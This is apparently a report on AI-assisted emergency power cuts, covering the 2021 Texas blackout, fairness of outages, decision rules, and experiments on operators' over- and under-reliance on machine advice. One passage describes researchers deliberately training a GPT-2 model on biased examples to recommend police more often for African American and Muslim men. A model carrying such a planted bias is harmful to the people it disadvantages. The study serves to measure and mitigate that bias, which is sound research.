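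The companies that cut the power followed load-shedding plans they had designed to spare critical sites. But most of the gas production and processing facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on the critical lists, so load shedding cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power stations that were already short of it. One obstacle was the state's application form for critical status, which excluded "field services" and may have deterred gas producers from applying. The investigators' report does not attribute any part in these events to AI.

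Software could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a gas compressor uses 5 MW and feeds a 300 MW power station. If the objective function values the compressor as an ordinary 5 MW customer, the software will cut it off as readily as any other, and the company may then have to find another 300 MW. A better value for *c* wouldn't help, because the model leaves out the power station's dependence on the compressor.

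Load shedding did reduce the gas supply to generators, but this feedback did not cause the disaster. FERC and NERC attribute 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production to loss of power, or 21.5 per cent in another passage. Those figures include outages from power lines brought down by the weather, which the investigators couldn't separate from load shedding. Freezing and other effects of the weather accounted for 58 per cent. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems had already failed or cut output by 14 February, before ERCOT shed any load.

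Texas also shows how protecting critical sites makes outages harder to share equally, because other customers must go without power for longer. Companies had to spare these sites and also reserve at least 25 per cent of demand for automatic disconnection, the last defence against collapse. On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT's orders required them to cut 14 to 28 per cent of demand by hand, and they struggled to rotate the cuts among the remaining circuits. If critical sites had made up 20 per cent of demand, a hypothetical figure, only 55 per cent would have been available for rotation, and a 28 per cent cut would have left each of those circuits dark about half the time. With 30 per cent protected, each would have been dark about 62 per cent of the time.

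Even facilities on the protected list may lose power. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### Which neighbourhoods lost power

The Texas Tribune's *Already hit hard by pandemic, Black and Hispanic communities suffer the blows* (2021) reported the week of the blackouts that million-dollar homes and modest ones both lost power, but that the suffering was unequal. In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah et al. (2023) later tried to measure who had lost power by comparing satellite images of Texas at night during the storm with images from the preceding 13 months. They classed each patch of land about 450 metres across as blacked out if it was much darker than usual, then matched the results to census areas, which typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

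In the areas with the largest minority populations, about 33 per cent of people lost power, compared with 18 to 19 per cent in predominantly white areas. Income by itself made little difference, with 22 to 24 per cent losing power at every level. When the researchers adjusted for county and other factors, the odds of an outage rose with both income and the minority share. In their models, wealthy areas with large minority populations fared worst.

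Early reports gave a larger gap. Soon after the storm, UMass Amherst announced that an analysis by the same research group had found that areas with a high minority share were four times more likely to have had an outage. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* cites figures of 47 per cent against 10 to 11 per cent from an early study. The 2023 paper is the better source because the researchers checked their method against Austin's utility records and voltage sensors in Houston. The method still missed about a quarter of the Houston squares where the sensors recorded an outage. A survey the paper cites found a much smaller gap, with 72 per cent of Latino and African American respondents losing power, compared with 66 per cent of white respondents.

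Shah et al. don't claim to know the cause. Storm damage, years of uneven investment and the companies' choices of circuits could all have contributed. Having a critical facility nearby lowered the odds of an outage by only 16 per cent, which is too little to explain the gap. That small advantage also raises a fairness question, since people who share a circuit with a hospital keep their power by luck.

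A load-shedding plan can produce an unequal result even if nobody who wrote it mentioned race. A company can check for this before winter by simulating a week of cuts under its plan and adding up the hours each neighbourhood would be without power. It should be wary of software trained on past outages, which may reproduce the old pattern as if it were an engineering requirement.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

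In its review, SAPEA argues that organisations should set their decision rules before a crisis and keep them independent of the tool they use, whether AI, a statistical model or expert judgement. The rules include thresholds for acting, principles for deciding who comes first, and loss functions, which score how bad each outcome would be. The objective function in the exercise is one such rule. SAPEA reasons that an organisation with these rules in place can justify a decision ethically, politically and legally even if the outcome is bad.

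Suppose a wider blackout would cost €200 million and cutting South for €1.92 million would certainly prevent it. A company that minimises its expected loss should cut South when the probability of a blackout exceeds 1.92/200, or about 1 per cent. If its priorities require it to cut North instead, at a cost of €4.8 million, the threshold rises to 4.8/200, or 2.4 per cent. The software can estimate the probability, but the threshold depends on the company's priorities and on how much risk it will accept. After an emergency, investigators can ask separately whether the estimate was sound and whether the threshold was reasonable. Both questions would be hard to answer if the supplier had combined the estimate and the threshold in one program. Keeping the priorities separate from the software also lets the company change supplier without changing its priorities.

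As evidence, SAPEA cites the trial that followed the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which it takes to show the legal risk of confusing an uncertain forecast with a decision rule. Tremors had shaken the city for months when a government commission of experts met on 31 March 2009. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, prosecutors said his reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake.

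Eos reported that the case concerned 29 of the deaths. In 2012 the court convicted all seven men and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Physics World, the judge wrote in a 943-page judgment that they were to blame for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by De Bernardinis's superior.

On 10 November 2014 an appeal court overturned most of that verdict, acquitting the six experts and reducing De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014). Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, published by INGV, the country's geophysics institute. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists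 acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The appeals weaken the case as a warning to forecasters, since the courts ultimately held none of the six experts criminally liable. SAPEA cites a 2012 article, which predates the appeals. Only the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official accused of turning an uncertain assessment into reassurance, remains, and it fits the advice to keep the two apart. If the authorities had agreed beforehand what to tell residents at each level of risk, he would have had a better message than that there was little to worry about. But nobody went to prison for lacking a decision rule, so the trial is weak evidence that having one protects a company in court.

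### When the rule meets a case nobody foresaw

The obvious objection to fixing priorities beforehand is that nobody can foresee every emergency. The companies in Texas used their lists of critical facilities, but the lists were wrong. An operator who notices that a rule is about to cut off the gas supply to a power station should surely ignore it, but the more firmly the company has told her to follow the rule, the less likely she is to ignore it.

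Leaving the priorities to her judgement isn't obviously safer, because she would have had to discover the gas problem herself, perhaps with nine minutes left. It would be better for a company to set firm aims but keep its lists open to revision. Some grid companies outside ERCOT did something like this during the storm. FERC and NERC report that two of them contacted gas companies, then either spared their sites or checked that they had their own generators. This suggests that staff at both companies understood the purpose of the list.

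The fictional company's rule might therefore read:

> Keep vital services running, including any site whose loss would reduce the supply of electricity, gas or water. Do not leave a person on medical equipment without power for longer than their battery lasts. Within these limits, divide the cut equally by time. Where equal turns are impossible, cut power to the area that has had the fewest hours without it this winter. The operator may depart from this order if following it would defeat its purpose. If she does, she must record which fact the rule did not allow for and tell the duty manager.

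In the exercise, with three-hour batteries, this rule leads to a two-hour outage in each area. It costs €1.44 million more than the cheapest option, or €7,200 for each of the 200 people in South whose equipment would otherwise have failed. Another company might reasonably refuse to pay that and offer those 200 people spare batteries instead.

The clause on departures is the risky part. If it is too broad, an influential firm can call and argue that its case is special. The requirement to name a missing fact helps, because the board already knew that some customers were important when it wrote the rule. Drills also help, because they reveal unforeseen cases in advance. After the storm, a Texas law required at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter, and a map of the electricity supply chain that officials must update every year. It also lets regulators designate as critical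 only those gas facilities that have prepared to operate in a weather emergency, which makes sense because protecting the power supply to a frozen gas well achieves nothing.

Priorities set in advance will still fail sometimes. They seem worth having because the common emergencies are the ones a company can prepare for, and because people can at least check a written rule for what it omits before an emergency.

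### People missing from the data

A rule that protects people on medical equipment works only for those the company knows about, because the software treats everyone else as healthy. Suppose the 40 people counted in North are only the one in five who have registered, while everyone in South has registered. North then also has 200 such people, and the medical reason for cutting it disappears. The people who don't register may be those who recently moved, don't speak the language well or distrust official lists.

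*Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management* (Gevaert, Carman and colleagues, 2021) describes how gaps in disaster data arise. Mobile phone records can show where people are before and after a disaster, but they undercount people without phones. Volunteers map places that have had disasters before, have active local mappers or interest development agencies, so rural and low-priority areas stay unmapped. Conflicting ways of identifying vulnerable people can also grossly underestimate how many live in poverty. Much of this evidence concerns poorer countries. A European grid company will have better maps, but it may not know more about who is ill.

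The usual remedy is an audit that compares how well the data cover different groups. This is difficult with maps and satellite images, which don't record anyone's income or ethnicity. Gevaert and colleagues suggest checking whether certain types of building are under-represented, since small buildings and poor roofing often indicate poverty. They also warn that outsiders can't simply guess which objects matter. When residents of slum areas looked at drone images of their neighbourhoods, their views of what was sensitive varied greatly between areas.

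More data won't settle what vulnerability means. In the Burkina Faso comparison mentioned earlier, the theory-based method, INFORM, applied a global standard and could use no more than 10 to 20 datasets. The statistical method could handle many more and avoid double counting, but it was hard to see why a commune had received its score. SAPEA reports that neither method represents humanitarian principles, such as humanity and impartiality. A company that buys a vulnerability score should therefore ask to see how its districts rank under a second method. If the ranking changes a lot, the score depends too much on the method to be used in deciding who loses power.

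A company could also avoid relying on such scores where possible. Taking equal turns requires no register, and shorter cuts protect unrecorded people too, which gives these approaches a considerable practical advantage over rules that seem more compassionate. If the company does use a register, it could have doctors and equipment suppliers offer registration, and treat an area's needs as unknown if suspiciously few people there are registered. Errors that remain in the data may also affect the operator, and a later section discusses an experiment on biased emergency advice that addresses this.

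### Who may set the weights

The previous section argued that software should not decide how much each person's interests count, so we need to determine which people should. A supplier's engineers can calculate how the ranking changes when *b* rises from €30 to €40, but they have no special authority on whether *b* should rise. Doctors know how long someone can manage without a ventilator, but not how much money firms should lose to spare that person the risk of going without one.

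The board has a better claim because it answers for the company, but it also has an interest in the result. If large customers can sue for lost production and households can't, the company benefits from a high weight on money. The residents have the most at stake, but South has twice as many people as North, so in a simple vote South's residents could choose to cut North every time. That would spare more patients in this exercise, but they could vote the same way if all the patients lived in North. People are more likely to choose fairly when they vote on a rule without knowing which area they will be in, which is why the planners changed the figures.

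Gevaert and colleagues use a definition of public accountability in which someone who makes plans must explain and justify them to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and its judgement can have consequences. Before the 2010 earthquake, developers in Port-au-Prince had no such forum for their building plans, and there was no record of an enforced building code. The fictional company's contractor was in a similar position, since nobody ever asked him about the original weights he chose.

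For a grid company, the natural forum for setting priorities is its regulator or an elected body. Texas took this route when its legislature ordered two state agencies to write rules on which gas facilities count as critical. But the committee the legislature created to map the supply chain and designate priority needs has three members, the executive directors of those agencies and the head of ERCOT. They should know which compressor feeds which power station, but they are less likely to know who relies on a ventilator at home, and the committee has no seat for someone who does.

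The company's board can propose the weights, but the regulator should approve them in public, after firms and residents from both areas have seen how each option would affect them. The regulator should publish the figures as statements people can dispute, such as "we would let firms lose up to €4,500 to spare one patient an hour without mains power". Many people will find that sentence uncomfortable, and some will say the figure is far too low, so they should have the chance to object in summer, while the board can still change it.

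## How far operators rely on machine advice

Suppose the regulator approves the board's rule, and the fictional company lets its software recommend which area to cut off. The operator could then over-rely on the software by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Either mistake can leave the wrong people without power, and testing the software alone can't show how often operators will make them.

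### Missed problems and bad instructions

Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. If a second line begins to overload and no alarm sounds, the operator may never look at the reading on her screen. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by closing a switch that her own diagram shows is faulty. In a formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, which appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

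Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid.

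*Automation*, a report on this work, compares performance on the same events with and without the aid and concludes that having the aid caused the extra omissions. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly. The aid's overall value therefore depends on how often it fails. Experimenters have to stage failures more often than a good product would produce them, so these results do not show that people are better off without such aids.

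Medical experiments show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent compared with no alerts, while incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 per cent. Errors of omission were more common than errors of commission, but the difference was statistically significant only when participants did simple tasks with interruptions. Operators who are repeatedly interrupted by phone calls may work under similar conditions.

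*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), an evidence review for nuclear regulators, cites a large randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, the harm would cancel the benefit if 20 to 28 per cent of the advice were bad. This is a rough guide, since clinicians who received both kinds of advice might learn to tell them apart.

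### Why people follow wrong advice

One reason operators rely on machine advice is that checking it takes effort. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and her co-authors argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Skipping a check can be reasonable rather than lazy. When advice is right 95 per cent of the time, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing wrong, and an operator with five minutes left has other work to do.

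People may also defer to a machine because they assume it knows more than they do. Stein describes pilots who had said a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but who shut one down in a simulator after such an alert. A company therefore learns little by asking operators what they would do.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes the best-known example of deference to a machine in an emergency. A robot guided people through a building, and the researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

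The experiment was small, and some participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in real danger. They also had only moments to think and no training in evacuating that building. Grid operators have years of training, so it would be wrong to expect all of them to follow bad advice. Still, the result suggests that seeing a system fail once won't necessarily make people cautious the next time they need help quickly.

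Operators who feel responsible may defer less to machine advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But those who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so an operator may sincerely report a check she didn't make.

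Divided attention is another cause. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions could apply to the operator on a January evening.

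A second operator may help less than expected. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unflagged events (omission errors) and followed wrong directives (commission errors) as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, plausibly because training can teach people to question a message, but omission errors occur when there is no message to question.

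Finally, people learn to trust a system that keeps being right. If the fictional company's software were right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, more than a third of operators would see no mistake in their first 100 recommendations, and so would have no experience of catching one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this situation by letting automation work correctly many times before its first failure. A company's drills should also include many correct recommendations before the first mistake, because operators who expect a mistake will be more alert than they would be on an ordinary evening.

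### Why people reject right advice

Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Researchers have paid less attention to disuse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Thirteen measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance separately.

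People harmed by under-reliance have just as good a complaint. If the software correctly recommends two hours without power in each area and the operator cuts South for four hours, batteries in medical equipment will run out because she rejected the advice. She may have been confident in her own judgement or considered software inferior in general. Swissgrid's operators made little use of their advisory tool because they were short of time as well as sceptical.

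False alarms can make under-reliance seem sensible. Suppose an overload that needs action occurs in one hour out of every 1,000. A detector catches 99 per cent of these overloads and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other hours. It will produce about ten false alarms for every real one, so an operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven and will ignore a real overload the other time.

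The company could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more overloads, and so would an operator who waits for an alarm. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The investigation listed too many false alarms and outdated procedures among several failings.

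Early errors can also make people sceptical of a system's later advice, as in experiments cited by Wang and Baiocchi (2026) in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. This seems to conflict with the evacuation study, where people followed a robot they had just seen fail. Urgency or the lack of an obvious alternative guide might explain the difference, but the two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways to be sure.

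### Why trust ratings aren't enough

Companies often ask users how much they trust a new tool, but this measures an attitude rather than reliance, which is what users do with the tool's advice. An operator may trust the software and still check it carefully, or follow it despite distrusting it because she has no time to work out anything better. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, that is, whether they accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

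Counting how often operators agree with the software isn't enough to measure how well they judge its advice. Suppose two operators each go through 100 drills in which the advice is right 95 times, and both have an agreement rate of 95 per cent. The first rejects the five wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes. The second rejects five right ones and follows all five wrong ones, so she makes ten mistakes.

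A better test asks the operator to choose before she sees the advice and lets her change her mind afterwards. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this method. It allows researchers to calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switches to the right choice, out of those where her first choice was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps to the right choice, out of those where her first choice was right and the advice was wrong.

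Suppose an operator runs 100 drills. In 20 of them, her first choice is wrong and the AI's advice is right, and she switches to the advice in 15. In another five, her first choice is right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her choice in two. Her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent and her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. Following the advice corrected 15 mistakes and caused three, so she made 12 fewer mistakes than she would have made alone.

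These measures leave out cases where the operator's first choice matches the advice. This is a serious gap for a control room, where a faulty sensor could mislead both the operator and the software. The measures also classify a rejection by whether the advice was correct, not by whether the operator had good reason to doubt it. If a field engineer gave her a false report that contradicted the software, rejecting correct advice may have been reasonable. A company should therefore read the record of each drill as well as count the results.

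### Experiments in a simulated control room

Amazu and colleagues designed an experiment much closer to a control-room emergency. Their 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The researchers gave each group a different set of tools.

| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
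| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the third, a fault in the cooling controls could overheat the reactor.

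The AI predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended the actions with the best expected outcome. It first used a model of the process to find a safe range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. If the agent's value fell outside the range, the system discarded it and showed the range instead.

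Amazu and colleagues found that ranking the alarms made a clear difference to how helpful participants found these tools. Ratings of the support from procedures didn't differ significantly between people with AI advice and people with on-screen procedures alone. The researchers take this as a sign that AI can be added without disrupting other tools, but similar ratings can't show that participants used the advice well.

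Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 25 people who had AI advice with 23 who had only the on-screen procedures, and analysed the performance of 21 from each group. The table shows the average time, in seconds, that participants took to make the first required switch and then the main correction.

| Fault | First switch, without AI | First switch, with AI | Correction, without AI | Correction, with AI |
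|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Reactor cooling | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Both improvements were statistically significant for the nitrogen fault, but only the faster first switch was significant for the pressure fault. Neither was significant for the cooling fault, the most complex of the three, and overall performance on it didn't differ between the groups. The AI helped most when the right response was fairly simple, although a larger experiment might have detected a benefit for the cooling fault too.

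According to the paper's abstract, the system can reduce mental workload, but the questionnaire results give limited support for this. People with AI advice reported less frustration, but their overall workload scores were not significantly different. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) later analysed physical measurements from 41 participants. Those with AI advice had smaller pupils during critical alarms, which suggests less mental effort. Their pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

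The pupil result is fairly strong statistically, but less mental effort isn't always better. A person may be thinking less because the software has removed a tedious search or because she has stopped following what is happening in the plant, and pupil size doesn't show which.

The researchers also tested situation awareness, meaning how well participants understood what was happening and what would happen next. Both groups rated their own awareness about equally, but the group with AI advice scored significantly lower when researchers questioned participants during the faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may be the reason.

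This comparison has a problem, because the two groups didn't always get the same questions. Amazu and colleagues asked one group which of two alarms needed checking first, but asked the AI group what the AI system was about. This could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Both groups got the same last question, about what would change in the plant after the participant had acted, and the AI group appears to have scored lower on that one as well.

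None of the three papers reports a test with deliberately wrong advice, so they can't show how often participants would have followed it. The papers describe the same experiment, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

Using students and a simulated plant limits the results. Tests on students can show whether newly trained people understand an interface and whether advice makes them faster, but not how often an experienced operator would catch an error. She might recognise a strange reading that means nothing to a student, but she might also have stopped checking after years of good advice, so it is not safe to assume that professionals would do better.

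A simulator lets researchers repeat the same fault and give wrong advice without hurting anyone. But participants know something will go wrong within minutes and nobody will die if they fail. Operators in a real control room may wait months for an emergency and then face one with phones ringing. The Turin results are a good reason for the fictional company to test its own operators on its own software, with some wrong advice included.

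### Time pressure, expertise and long use

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators use AI advice when they lack the time to follow ordinary procedures, and that they be encouraged to follow the procedures otherwise. This would help preserve their understanding of the plant. But they would then use the software mainly when they had the least time to check its advice, and with little practice at judging it. They would need regular drills under time pressure to make up for that.

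Little direct evidence exists on how time pressure changes reliance on control-room advice. Stein cites experiments on risky choices in which time pressure affected choices involving losses but had little effect on choices between gains. People in a hurry were also more sensitive to how the options were framed. These findings might apply to load shedding, which is a choice between losses, but the experiments were not about machine advice. Stein also notes that clinicians deferred to AI in studies without the usual time pressure of clinical work. Giving the operator ten more minutes would let her check the advice but wouldn't guarantee that she did.

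According to Stein, systematic reviews find that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices, though they still make both types of error. In one experiment, junior doctors interpreted heart traces correctly 57 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the time with a system that researchers had manipulated to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely more heavily on AI as tasks become harder. However, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, so the research is better evidence about members of the public than about grid operators.

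Wang and Baiocchi show how a short trial can give the wrong impression of a tool that people will use for years. They separate the effect of receiving advice for the first time from the habituation effect, the further change caused by having received it before. The overall effect is the sum of the two. Suppose first-time users make six fewer bad decisions per 100 than people without the tool, but regular users make eight more than first-time users. A one-day trial would show six fewer bad decisions per 100, but the company would eventually see two more per 100 than it would without the tool.

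Those numbers are invented. Habituation can also be beneficial if people learn when the advice is reliable, but most trials can't show whether this happens. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

They propose solving this by starting and stopping the advice at different times for different people, while giving it to some throughout and to others not at all. The fictional company could adapt this by introducing its software to one team of operators in October and another in January, then comparing them in the same drills. Taking the software away from some operators for a while would also show whether they had lost skills, a problem discussed in a later section.

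### When human review improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

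A person can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, so this doesn't mean that AI makes people worse at their jobs. Stein cites a more recent trial in which GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy in a chest pain exercise from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. The trial shows that doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but not that they did better than GPT-4 alone. The systems in the pooled experiments are also old. If newer ones are right more often, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to reject good advice by accident.

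A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the fictional company's software is right 95 per cent of the time. The operator catches a share *c* of the wrong advice and rejects a share *r* of the right advice. Assume that every rejection reverses the outcome, so that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one. The share of right decisions is then

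0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.05*c*.

If 95% of recommendations are right, an operator who always follows them will be right 95% of the time. An operator who reviews them will do better only if 0.05*c* is greater than 0.95*r*, where *c* is the share of wrong recommendations the operator corrects and *r* is the share of right ones the operator rejects. This requires *c* to be more than 19 times *r*. Because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, even a small tendency to reject right advice causes many mistakes.

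Suppose an operator catches 60 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 5 per cent of right advice. Over 2,000 decisions, the software gives 100 wrong recommendations and 1,900 right ones. She misses 40 of the wrong ones and rejects 95 of the right ones, so she makes 135 mistakes, compared with 100 if she had followed every recommendation. Accuracy falls from 95 to 93.25 per cent. Even if she caught 90 per cent of the wrong advice, accuracy would reach only 94.75 per cent.

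The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, though. Her review prevents 60 cases of following wrong advice but causes 95 cases of rejecting right advice, so it reduces total harm if following wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times (95/60) as harmful as rejecting right advice.

Suppose that following wrong advice would lead to a wider blackout costing €200 million, while rejecting right advice would lead the operator to choose a power cut costing €2.88 million more than the advised one. The first mistake costs about 69 times as much, so the operator's review of the advice is well worth having. But if she doubts right advice for so long that she misses the Last Time To Decide, her delay also causes the blackout. Both mistakes then cost the same, and her review does more harm than good.

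The result also depends heavily on the software's reliability. The next table is for the same operator, who catches 60 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 5 per cent of right advice.

| Advice that is right | Right decisions after review | Review reduces harm if following wrong advice costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 0.2 times as much as rejecting right advice |
| 95% | 93.25% | 1.6 times as much |
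| 99% | 94.65% | 8.25 times as much |

The company must therefore know how reliable its software is in emergencies, which an average over the whole year would hide. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary days might be right only 70 per cent of the time after two lines have failed. The same operator's changes would then make its routine advice worse and its emergency advice much better.

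The calculation leaves out some complications. If there are five possible actions, an operator who correctly rejects the first may still choose another bad one. If several actions would work, rejecting right advice may do no harm. An operator who becomes more suspicious also tends to catch more wrong advice and reject more right advice, so telling her to be more sceptical could make the result better or worse. She needs evidence to tell good advice from bad, and how the software presents its advice can affect whether she gets that evidence.

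To use the calculation, the company has to measure both shares in drills. At the software's normal error rate, the company would need about 400 drills to see 20 wrong recommendations. It could plant errors more often, but operators would soon start looking for them. Even 20 wrong recommendations would give only a rough estimate. If operators caught 12 of them, the true share could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent, and the cost ratio at which review starts to help could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. Grid companies with the same software could pool their drill results to get a better estimate.

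## Choosing how the advice is presented

The fictional company's software can present the same calculation in several ways. It could tell the operator to cut North, list the areas in order, or show what each cut would do and leave the comparison to her. It could also just warn her that a line will overload, or wait for her to propose a plan and then criticise it. The presentation affects how fast she can act, how likely she is to follow wrong advice, and how far the decision is her own, in the sense that she made it for reasons she could state afterwards.

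### Five forms of advice

| Form | Speed | Over-reliance | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Fastest, since she only has to agree | Likely, because she must look for alternatives herself | Weak if her only reason is that the software said so |
| Ranked list | Fast if she takes the top option | Likely for the top option, though she can see others | Depends on whether she knows what the ranking measures |
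| Several options with evidence for and against each | Often slower, because she has to compare them | Less likely, but evidence can mislead too | Strong, because she weighs the options |
| Warning without a recommendation | Quick to read, but she has to find the remedy | Unlikely for the remedy, but she may assume that no warning means no problem | Strong |
| Critique of her own plan | Slow if she has no plan yet | She may take a lack of criticism as approval | Strongest |

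Researchers have tested some of these forms much more than others, so parts of the table are only reasonable guesses. A ranked list hides how far apart the options are, since North comes first whether it is slightly better than South or much better.

Software that critiques the operator's plan probably suits experienced operators best. If an operator proposes cutting power to South for four hours, the software can warn her that batteries there last only three. A newcomer who has no plan to critique would get no help while the line heats up.

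### Prescribing an action or flagging a feature

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how the wording of advice changes its influence. In 2021 they recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an online experiment. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African American, and whether it described him as Muslim or left out his religion.

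One group had no AI. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest the police much more often for African American or Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as a prescription, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". They saw no flag when the prescription would have been to call for medical help.

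Without AI, neither clinicians' nor non-experts' decisions differed significantly by race or religion. With biased prescriptions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54 per cent higher for African American men than for white men, and 49 per cent higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds were 55 and 72 per cent higher. If clinicians called the police on 30 per cent of white men, for example, odds 54 per cent higher would mean calling the police on about 40 per cent of African American men. With biased flags, decisions did not differ significantly by race or religion.

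The researchers also measured how much a suggestion to call the police multiplied the odds that participants would call. A value of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| | Unbiased prescription | Biased prescription | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags protected people from bad advice partly by weakening the influence of all advice. Non-experts did not significantly follow even the unbiased flags. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones, which is what a company would want. Adam and colleagues say clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model suggested, but they aren't certain.

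The study compared how participants treated different groups, so it doesn't show which wording led to more correct decisions. Stating a man's race outright may also have put participants on their guard, and the researchers accept that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed biases they missed. A flag is neutral only if it applies to both areas. If the operator's screen marks the patients in South in red and shows nothing about North, she will read it as advice to cut North.

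### Evidence for every option

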